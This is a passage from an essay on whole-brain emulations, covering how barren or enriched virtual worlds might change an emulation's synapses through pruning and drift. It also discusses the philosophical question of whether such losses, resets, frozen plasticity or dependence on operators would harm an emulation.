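The most complete design would also include glia, hormones and the other chemicals that affect synapses. In this emulation, a barren room could change the wiring, synapse strength, signal speed and stress hormone levels. If the builders got all the rules right, the emulation should come to differ from a copy in a rich world in roughly the ways that IC rats differ from EC rats.

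Glia could affect both the growth and the loss of synapses. Fauth and colleagues explain that astrocytes release substances that help synapses form, while microglia remove synapses that carry certain molecular marks. If barren surroundings left an emulation with fewer astrocytes, its neurons might gain synapses more slowly even with their own growth rules unchanged.

Rats reared in darkness have fewer astrocytes, and an enriched cage made up for the loss only if it included a running wheel. *Increased physical activity is not enough to recover astrocytic population from dark-rearing* reports that exercise alone didn't make up for it either. Darkness also leaves fewer neurons wrapped in perineuronal nets. In *Enhancement of visual cortex plasticity by dark exposure*, nets surrounded 59% of one type of inhibitory neuron in normally reared mice and 42.5% in dark-reared mice. To reproduce these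 changes, an emulation would need to include astrocytes and perineuronal nets, which a connectome of neurons leaves out, and rules for how activity affects them.

Stress hormones could change connections even without any difference in learning. If stress acted as it did on the immobilised rats in Bangalore, a distressed emulation might lose connections in the hippocampus and gain them in the amygdala. This would happen only if the builders had modelled how the brain triggers the release of stress hormones and how those hormones act on neurons.

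Even this emulation would not respond to anything that its virtual body or world does not simulate. A mouse without a nest can get cold in a bare cage, but an emulated mouse would not get cold unless someone programmed temperature into its world. If running increases neurogenesis partly through signals from the muscles, virtual running would not have the full effect unless the virtual body also produced those signals.

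### Drift

Synapses also change independently of experience. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, measured how much of the change is spontaneous. They looked for pairs of synapses that linked the same two cultured rat neurons. Since both synapses receive the same signals, they should grow and shrink together if activity controls their size.

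The paired synapses changed together only modestly more than unrelated ones. Dvorkin and Ziv estimated that the specific history of activity explained about 40% of the changes in size, processes affecting the whole cell about 10%, and spontaneous processes the other 50%. These neurons grew in a dish without a body or senses, so the proportions may differ in a living brain.

Nagaoka and colleagues found spontaneous turnover in living adult mice too. Mice in a larger cage with patterned wallpaper formed new spines faster than mice in ordinary cages, but not when the researchers blocked NMDA receptors in the visual cortex, so the enrichment effect depended on activity. Ordinary spine turnover, however, continued even when drugs eliminated the calcium signals that normally accompany activity. In cultured neurons, silencing slowed synaptic change by roughly half but didn't stop it, according to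 *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity*.

A realistic emulation would therefore drift in both rich and barren worlds, but how well experience corrects the drift might differ between them. Bauer and colleagues cite evidence that smelling an odour every day halves the drift in how the smell-processing cortex responds to it. If the same applies to memories, an emulation with nothing to remind it of its past might gradually lose them, even if its number of connections stayed constant.

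Not every brain area works this way. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* describes mice that had mastered a task and then either practised it daily or went a week without it. The responses of their prefrontal cells changed equally in both cases. Some studies found that experience increased drift in the hippocampus. Most connections in an adult brain are also durable. Runge and colleagues describe four-month-old mice in which 96% of the spines in the visual cortex lasted at least 30 days.

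Builders could imitate the drift with random numbers. *Intrinsic Spine Dynamics Are Critical for Recurrent Network Learning* uses fluctuations that average zero and are larger for larger spines, in line with measurements from brain tissue. An emulation without these fluctuations might keep its memories longer than the original brain would have, but it would be a less faithful copy.

### What software changes

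Synapses use energy, which is a reason for a living brain not to keep every connection it forms. That reason doesn't apply to an emulation, but each of its connections takes up memory, and the program has to send signals across it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware limits on models of mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of communication between processors. Builders might therefore prune unused connections to save money, in which case an emulation in a barren world could lose some of its wiring for reasons unrelated to biology.

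The builders could also switch off decay, but they would then have to stop growth too or set some other limit. In the worked example, a neuron that kept gaining 100 synapses a day and lost none would double its total in 100 days and go on growing. Switching off all pruning might also make the emulation work less well, since mice with delayed pruning grow up with weaker communication between brain regions. A safer option for an idle period might be to pause the whole program, because nothing drifts or decays when no simulated time passes.

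The faster an emulation runs, the sooner these changes would happen in real time. At 1,000 times real speed, the 80 simulated days in the example would take 1.9 hours. An emulation left running in an empty room for those 1.9 hours could lose more than a thousand synapses per neuron.

Some small systems already run that fast. *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019) describes BrainScaleS-2, a family of chips whose electronic neurons and synapses work about 1,000 times faster than biological ones. A built-in processor can rewire them. But plasticity may be harder to speed up than firing. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) reports an accurate version of a detailed learning rule on the chip, but only for a single synapse, and names the speed of the built-in processors as one of the main constraints.

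High speed could also make an emulation's world more barren. Suppose a human emulation runs at 1,000 times real speed and relies on ordinary people for company. If a person takes ten seconds to reply, the emulation waits nearly three simulated hours. Even someone who talked to it all day could provide very little conversation per simulated hour, so it would need other emulations running at a similar speed, or something else to do.

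### A test with copies

Once a plastic emulation exists, experimenters could test the effect of its surroundings by running copies of it in different worlds. They might put 20 copies in a rich world, 20 in a barren one and 20 in something like a standard cage. All 60 would start with identical connections and memories, whereas even littermates from an inbred strain start with different brains.

Each copy would need its own sequence of random numbers. Otherwise, identical copies in identical rooms might all do the same thing, and 20 of them would provide no more evidence than one. The variation within each group would show how much the copies diverge through drift and chance, and so how large a difference between the groups would have to be before we could attribute it to their worlds.

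The experimenters would also keep the original file as a baseline, which the Berkeley comparisons of enriched and isolated rats lacked. By checking every synapse against the original, they could tell how much of the difference between the copies came from connections weakening or disappearing in the barren world, and how much from connections that only the rich-world copies gained.

The experimenters could test memory with a maze that the original had learned before the copying, and learning with a new maze. But a maze is a form of enrichment, and in the goggles experiment, a few hours of varied patterns once a week substantially reduced the effect of the restricted view. The experimenters should therefore save each copy at intervals and test a duplicate, so that the copy in the barren room never sees the maze.

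The three measures might give conflicting results. If the barren-world copies had fewer connections but remembered the old maze and learned the new one normally, they evidently hadn't needed the missing connections for either task. If they had as many connections as the others but had forgotten the old maze, drift would be a likely explanation. If they learned slowly at first and then caught up, they would resemble the isolated rats at Berkeley.

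Further copies could show which parts of the world and which plasticity rules mattered. One group might only watch a recording of the rich world, like the observer rats. Others could run in the barren room with a single rule switched off, such as drift, pruning or homeostatic growth, which researchers could never do so cleanly in rats.

The results would apply to that emulation and its rules, but the rules might not match how rat brains change. The builders could check whether the emulation reproduces known animal results, such as the shift in neurons' preferred angles when animals wear goggles and the recovery afterwards. They should keep some of these results for testing and not use them to adjust the model, because matching a result the model was tuned to fit doesn't show that it can predict one.

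## Would losing brain structure or abilities harm an emulation?

An experiment with copies might show that living in a barren world made an emulation lose a fifth of its connections. To conclude that the world harmed the emulation, we would also have to accept that the emulation is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake, and that losing connections goes against those interests.

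### Could an emulation have interests?

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy: we should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental life as the original, and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, the impulse to pinch an emulated mouse's tail is cruel too.

Sandberg doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it, so he prefers to err on the side of caution. Experimenters might give an emulated animal virtual painkillers or leave its pain system out of the model. Boredom would probably be harder to leave out, since it may not depend on a single separable system.

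If it is wrong to keep a rat alone in a bare cage, the principle suggests that it is also wrong to keep an emulated rat alone in a bare virtual room. But the principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and it provides no evidence that the emulated rat feels anything. How it applies also depends on which of the rat's needs the builders copied.

The main objection is that software has no experiences, so an emulation could behave exactly like a bored rat without being bored. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's version, in which consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. A model of wiring and firing would then leave out something consciousness requires. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in a prize-winning 2025 essay, argued that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation.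 A much more detailed emulation might still be conscious on Mandelbaum's view, but on Seth's view extra detail alone wouldn't make it conscious.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) disagree. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, they think the right computation can produce consciousness on any hardware, and that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue more abstractly in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that two beings deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and that some possible AIs would not differ from people in any such way. Seth could reply that being alive is a relevant difference, so the argument doesn't settle the dispute.

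Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite two surveys of expert opinion. About 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22% rejected or leaned against it. Among consciousness scientists, 67% thought machines could be conscious and 12% thought they could not. Bradley and Saad suggest it would be reasonable to give a human emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having interests. They think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter as much as a person's.

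They argue that even a 1% chance would require a justification for treating an emulation badly, because developers could run many copies for a very long time. Their percentages are judgements rather than calculations, and they apply to a faithful human emulation. The figure might be much lower for a rat model made of point neurons.

*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint prompted by Eon's virtual fly, argues that brain emulation will make digital suffering measurable. Researchers could check whether an emulated mouse's neural activity matched that of a distressed mouse, but Seth could accept the match and still deny that the emulation felt distress. The rest of this discussion assumes that the emulation has interests.

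### What would make the loss bad?

Whether lost connections matter depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. The table compares several accounts, and the last column shows what each one implies for an emulation that has lost connections and abilities in a barren room but is content there.

| Account | What is good for an individual | When lost structure is bad | The contented emulation |
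|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and freedom from suffering | If it reduces pleasure or causes suffering | Fairly well off, but may be missing pleasures |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what it wants | If it frustrates a desire | Well off, if it wants nothing more |
| Objective goods | Things like knowledge and friendship, wanted or not | If it reduces those goods | Badly off |
| Perfectionism | Developing and using the abilities typical of its kind | If it removes such an ability | Badly off |
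| Rollin's telos | Meeting the interests that follow from its nature | If it leaves those interests unmet | Depends on whether the interests remain |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | Real opportunities to live as its species characteristically does | If it closes off an opportunity | Badly off if those opportunities are missing |

Synapses aren't valuable in themselves on any of these accounts. Perfectionism comes closest, because it implies that losing an important ability is bad even if the individual never misses it. But an emulation that lost a fifth of its synapses and could still do everything it did before would have lost nothing that a perfectionist values. And if its plasticity rules made neurons grow extra connections in a barren room, that growth alone wouldn't make it better off.

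On a hedonist view, the loss might harm an emulation later, even if it was comfortable in its room, by making it less able to enjoy a richer world. How much harm this did would depend on whether the emulation could recover, as isolated rats often do.

On the desire account, the loss may affect people and rats differently. A human emulation might want to keep its memories and mind intact. Decline caused by a barren room would then frustrate that desire even if the emulation never noticed it. A rat presumably has no desires about its own brain, so the loss would harm it only by affecting other things it wants, such as food or company.

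### Content with little

Would an emulation whose abilities had shrunk to fit its room be better off than one that still wanted more? Philosophers have debated a similar question about chickens. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) discusses proposals to breed blind hens for egg farms, where sighted hens often injure each other by pecking. In a 1985 study, hens blinded by a mutation did not peck out each other's feathers, and they laid more eggs on less food. If blind hens suffer less, a hedonist seems to have reason to prefer them, but most people find the idea repellent.

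Later experiments made blindness look much worse for the hens. In one, nearly 30% of the birds from a blind line died, compared with 4% of sighted birds. Adults blind from hatching spent 8% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21% for sighted hens, and blind birds often walked into objects and other birds. They also stayed less close to the flock. Sandøe and colleagues think the blind birds probably still needed company but were less able to get it. They consider it very unlikely that blindness had removed the need.

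An emulation could have the same problem if the connections that support a skill decay faster than those that support the wish to use it. Meagher and Mason's mink, for example, were still interested in the world after months in plain cages. So builders should not count on an emulation becoming content with a barren room.

If an emulation did lose an ability, along with the desire to use it, a hedonist could still object that it was missing pleasures it might have had. Someone who counts only satisfied desires would find it harder to object, as Sandøe and colleagues point out, because a desire that no longer exists can't be frustrated.

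The philosopher Bernard Rollin uses the Greek word telos for an animal's nature, and thinks that good treatment includes fulfilling that nature as well as preventing pain. But he writes that "Telos is not sacred" and accepts changing an animal's nature if the change makes the animal happier and harms no one else. He objects to thwarting the interests that an animal has. An emulated rat that still needed company would therefore be badly off in an empty room from the first day, before it had lost any synapses. If builders removed its need for company, Rollin's objection would largely disappear.

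John Webster, an animal welfare scientist, takes the stricter view that confining a pregnant sow in a narrow stall insults her nature even if no one can detect any stress. Sandøe and colleagues reply that defenders of this view need to explain how something can matter morally when it doesn't matter to the animal or anyone else.

Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach offers one possible explanation. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argues that animals are entitled to opportunities for a life characteristic of their species, including movement, play and relationships. She does not treat contentment as proof of a good life, because animals, like people, can adapt to bad conditions. One of her examples is Martin Seligman's experiments with dogs. Many dogs that had been given electric shocks they could not control made little effort to escape later shocks they could have avoided.

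This gives a good reason to distrust contentment that comes from deprivation. But it doesn't prove that all simple lives are bad, and it requires us to decide which species' standards apply to an emulation. An emulated rat may have a rat's needs, but it doesn't need to breed to keep its kind alive or run to protect its heart. The species standard is a better guide for a close copy than for a mind designed to have different needs.

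Bradley and Saad apply a similar concern to human emulations. They imagine Emma, an emulation based on brain scans from thousands of people, whose developers limit her abilities to keep her safe and useful. They argue that this is wrong because it would be wrong to limit a human in the same way. Letting her develop later would not undo the wrong of having held her back. Leaving an emulation in a barren room could have much the same effect, even if no one intended it.

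### Worse off than what?

On the comparative account of harm, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been:

harm = welfare in the alternative − actual welfare

A positive result means harm, and a negative one means a benefit. The result depends heavily on the alternative. In this invented example, an emulated rat in a barren virtual room has a welfare score of 3.

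| Alternative | Welfare in the alternative | Result for the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| The original rat's life in a group cage | 5 | Harm of 2 |
| The original rat's life in a solitary cage | 2 | Benefit of 1 |
| A rich virtual world | 8 | Harm of 5 |
| Never being run | 0, if it has a score at all | Benefit of 3, or no comparison |

Comparing an emulation with the scanned original makes the emulation's treatment look better if the original lived badly. It also misses abilities the emulation could have developed but didn't. A young emulation might gain some abilities in a barren room but far more in an enriched one. If it were kept in the barren room, a before-and-after comparison would show only improvement. Comparing how it would develop in each room would also show how much it had failed to gain.

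A rich world is therefore usually the more informative comparison, but it may not be what would otherwise have happened. If the builders were willing to pay only for an empty room, they would otherwise not have run the emulation at all. They could then excuse the room by saying that they were unwilling to provide anything better.

Bradley and Saad consider a possible defence of Emma's developers, that her life might be good overall and the only realistic alternative might have been never creating her. They reply first that developers probably wouldn't pay to give emulations good lives, just as most people buy cheaper meat instead of meat from animals that lived well. Second, benefiting someone doesn't make it acceptable to wrong them. Schwitzgebel's example is that helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her on the nose. Third, a good life for the final version of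 Emma can't compensate the earlier versions that the developers deleted.

The second reply is stronger against deliberate cruelty than against a dull room, because a dull room is more like a failure to provide something. But people who create a dependent being usually have a duty to provide for it. A parent could not defend keeping a child in a bare room by saying that the child would otherwise not exist.

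### Moved there or started there

Suppose a woman has her brain scanned, and her emulation wakes in an empty virtual room. If the emulation is a continuation of her, she has gone from an ordinary life to a barren one, and comparing the two lives is fairly simple. Bostrom and Shulman think emulation can be a form of survival, much like regaining consciousness after a coma.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival. The most common answer was that an emulation could mostly or fully count as reviving the original person. The survey combined "mostly" with "fully", and people in this field have unusual reasons to hope that emulation would revive someone. But even if the emulation were a new person, it would remember the woman's friends and expect to see them again, so isolation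 would be painful for it for much the same reasons as for her.

Suppose that builders start a new mind in the empty room and it never knows anything else. It has not lost a richer life, and if the builders had planned a richer world, they might have created a different mind. Derek Parfit called this kind of puzzle the non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given it a better start. The actual child's life is still worth living, so her decision did not make that child worse off. Yet most people think she had a good reason to wait.

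Sandøe and colleagues, drawing on work by Clare Palmer and others, make the same point about hens. Blinding a sighted hen takes something from her, whereas a hen bred to be blind never had sight to lose, and without that breeding a different hen would have existed instead.

The non-identity problem applies to some emulations but not all. If the builders could have loaded the same starting file into either world, the same mind could have had the richer life, and the comparative account can still count the barren room as a harm. The problem arises more clearly when the choice of world changes the file, for instance if builders design a simpler mind to suit a cheaper room. We readily say that an orphanage harmed the children who grew up in it, and we don't usually say that it made them different individuals, which is a reason to doubt that growing up in a barren world produces a different individual.

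The non-identity defence also applies only to the decision to start the emulation. Once the emulation is running, it is a particular individual, and its builders can choose each day whether to improve its surroundings. Leaving it in the empty room for another month could make it worse off than it would otherwise have been, even if creating it did not.

### Harm without a comparison

Another response is to stop defining harm as making someone worse off. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that an act harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or disability, even if they would otherwise have been no better off or would never have existed.

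On this account, creating a mind that is lonely or badly impaired can harm it even if its life is worth living. The benefits of that life may be a reason to create it, but Harman thinks they don't justify the harm when the creator could have given similar benefits to someone else without harming them. Builders who could run a different mind in a good world would therefore have a strong reason to do that instead.

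It is hard to decide which states are bad. Harman suggests comparing an individual's state with the normal healthy state of its species. This works fairly well for chronic pain but less well for brain structure. A healthy common shrew, for example, normally has a smaller brain in winter. A month-old emulation has no species of its own, so we would have to choose whether to compare it with a wild rat, a laboratory rat or other emulations. If almost all emulations lived in barren rooms, comparing them with one another would make deprivation look normal.

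Bostrom and Shulman propose a standard that avoids some of this difficulty. They think digital minds should spend nearly all their subjective time above the zero point on a scale of welfare and never fall far below it. They add that builders should not excuse a probably miserable life by saying that the mind is glad to exist, since the builders could have engineered that approval. Their standard could rule out a miserable life without comparing it with any alternative, but it might permit a contented life with few abilities if the scale measured only pleasure and pain.

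*Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* rejects the non-identity defence of breeding farm animals with reduced capacities and emphasises the relationship between farmers and their animals. On such a view, creating a mind with few needs so that it is cheaper to keep could be wrong because of how the creator treats the mind's dependence, even if the mind has a tolerable life.

### Backups and resets

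Builders could protect an emulation in a way that isn't possible for animals, by saving a copy of its state before a stay in a barren world and restoring it afterwards. In the earlier worked example, a neuron lost about 1,260 of its 10,000 synapses in 80 days. Restoring the file from the first day would bring back all the lost synapses.

The reset would also erase every memory from those 80 days. Sandberg calls such losses "partial deaths" and thinks they seem less bad than ordinary death, because most of the individual's memories and identity survive. If the emulation spent the time in an empty room, it might lose little that it valued. But a human emulation could have spent those 80 days working out an idea or coming to terms with a bereavement, and the reset would erase that too.

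Resetting an emulation that was lonely for 80 days doesn't undo the loneliness it experienced, even if its successor remembers none of it. Suppose the builders restore the original file every 30 days for a year. The neuron never falls below about 9,375 synapses, so a yearly inspection would show a brain in good condition. But there would still have been about twelve months of loneliness, and the emulation might never have had long enough to get used to it.

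In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, developers reset her for their own benefit. Her performance declines after about a hundred subjective years, so they repeatedly return her to an earlier, more productive state. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. Her brain may be in excellent condition after each reset, but the developers are still deceiving her and erasing parts of her life, so preserving its structure is not enough to show that they are treating her well.

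An ideal repair would restore the lost connections and keep the new memories. But learning and disuse may have changed the same synapses, so engineers would have to tell the two kinds of change apart, which nobody can do across a whole brain.

Bradley and Saad object that saving backups of an emulation may reduce the risk of wrongly destroying it, but only by increasing the number of minds that developers create. They also see no clear rule for when to make a backup and no clear way to ensure that no one eventually deletes it. Their objection seems stronger for copies that have run separately than for files that have never run, which have had no experiences of their own. BioEdge also raises the question of whether an emulated being is dead if identical copies of it remain.

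Bostrom and Shulman are more favourable to storage. They recommend saving enough information about today's most advanced AIs for people to reconstruct them later and improve their lives, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of a system's running costs on this might be reasonable. They also propose letting earlier saved versions of a digital mind approve or veto later changes after seeing the effects.

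That procedure could help with an emulation that had become content with little. Builders could restart the earlier version, describe what had happened, and ask whether it would accept the change. With an emulated rat, they could instead let the earlier version choose between the two worlds. The answer would be useful evidence but not decisive, because the earlier self might fear a change it would later welcome. The builders would also have started another mind, and would have to decide what to do with it afterwards.

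### Frozen plasticity

Builders could instead prevent decline by keeping the emulation's connections from changing. Its abilities would then survive any stay in a barren room, but it could not learn anything lasting. A human emulation might then resemble Henry Molaison, an American patient whose surgeon removed much of his hippocampus in 1953. Molaison could hold a conversation and remember much of his earlier life, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. Unlike the emulation, he could still improve at some skills with practice.

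Whether freezing an emulation's synapses would harm it also depends on the account of welfare. A hedonist could accept freezing if the emulation's days were pleasant, but freezing would not improve the experience of living in an empty room, and it might prolong distress by preventing the emulation from adapting. It would also frustrate the desires of a human emulation that wanted to learn. A perfectionist would consider the ability to learn important in itself, and freezing would protect existing abilities but prevent the emulation from learning new ones.

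The builders might freeze only some connections, or allow learning but stop unused synapses from decaying. These compromises could preserve more of what the emulation values, but learning often requires old connections to change, and growth without pruning causes its own problems.

Pausing the whole emulation would avoid more of the harm, because a paused emulation has no experiences and forms no new desires. The pause could still harm a human emulation if its friends died in the meantime or no one ever restarted it. But if an emulation would otherwise spend a month with nothing to do and no one to talk to, pausing it would usually be kinder.

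Removing the capacity to suffer is a less reliable solution. Bradley and Saad think disabling Emma's pain centre from the start would probably impair her ability to function, which would be bad for her in another way. It also wouldn't give her the goods that a perfectionist or Nussbaum cares about.

### Dependence on the operator

An emulation could not decide any of these things for itself unless its operator allowed it. Chomanski starts from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one individual is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish, only the other can provide it, and the other is free to withhold it. An emulation in a barren world meets all three conditions. It may need company and things to explore, only the operator can add them, and the operator may have no obligation to do so.

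Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. An emulation would be less vulnerable if several independent people could improve its world, if it had less need of what its world lacks, or if rules limited the operator's choices. He compares its position to a very small child's, except that the emulation could remain dependent for its whole existence, even if it had an adult's mind. Adults also depend on others, for instance when they board an aeroplane, but they normally choose to do so, whereas a new emulation has not agreed to depend on its operator.

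Chomanski thinks dependence alone doesn't make it wrong to create an emulation. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a life. The genie will also implant a device that gives Balthasar complete control over the resulting person's mind, including the power to kill them. Chomanski thinks accepting would be permissible in a world where everyone reliably acted justly, but wrong in one where people enjoyed cruelty. Real people are mostly self-interested, so whether accepting is permissible depends on what institutions would prevent them from doing.

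Chomanski doubts that licensing, official inspections or research ethics boards would be enough to protect emulations, because regulators are also self-interested and often poorly informed. He suggests that emulations could earn money and pay competing companies for protection. Dissatisfied emulations could switch to another company, so each company would have a reason to protect them well.

This would work best for capable emulations with outside contacts, and worst for those in barren worlds. An emulation alone in an empty room may have no income and no way to contact a protection company. If it had lost abilities, it would also be less able to recognise that it needed help. Bostrom and Shulman propose something like child protection services for digital minds, with powers to check what happens inside private computers. The emulation would not have to ask for these inspections, but they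 would require intrusive monitoring.

Chomanski notes that if emulation preserves a person's identity, people could arrange protection before they are scanned. A contract might guarantee company, varied surroundings and the right to ask for a pause. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* observes that people might worry more about running on a computer controlled by someone with other priorities if they believe the emulation would really be them.

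An emulated rat could not sign such a contract. Extending animal welfare law to it might not help much, since the United States Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice most used in research. Chomanski instead proposes letting other people sue on an emulated animal's behalf and keep part of any damages. This would give outsiders a financial reason to look for neglected emulations, though it could also reward them for finding abuse instead of preventing it. To win a case about a barren room, they would still have to show that the room lacked something the animal needed.
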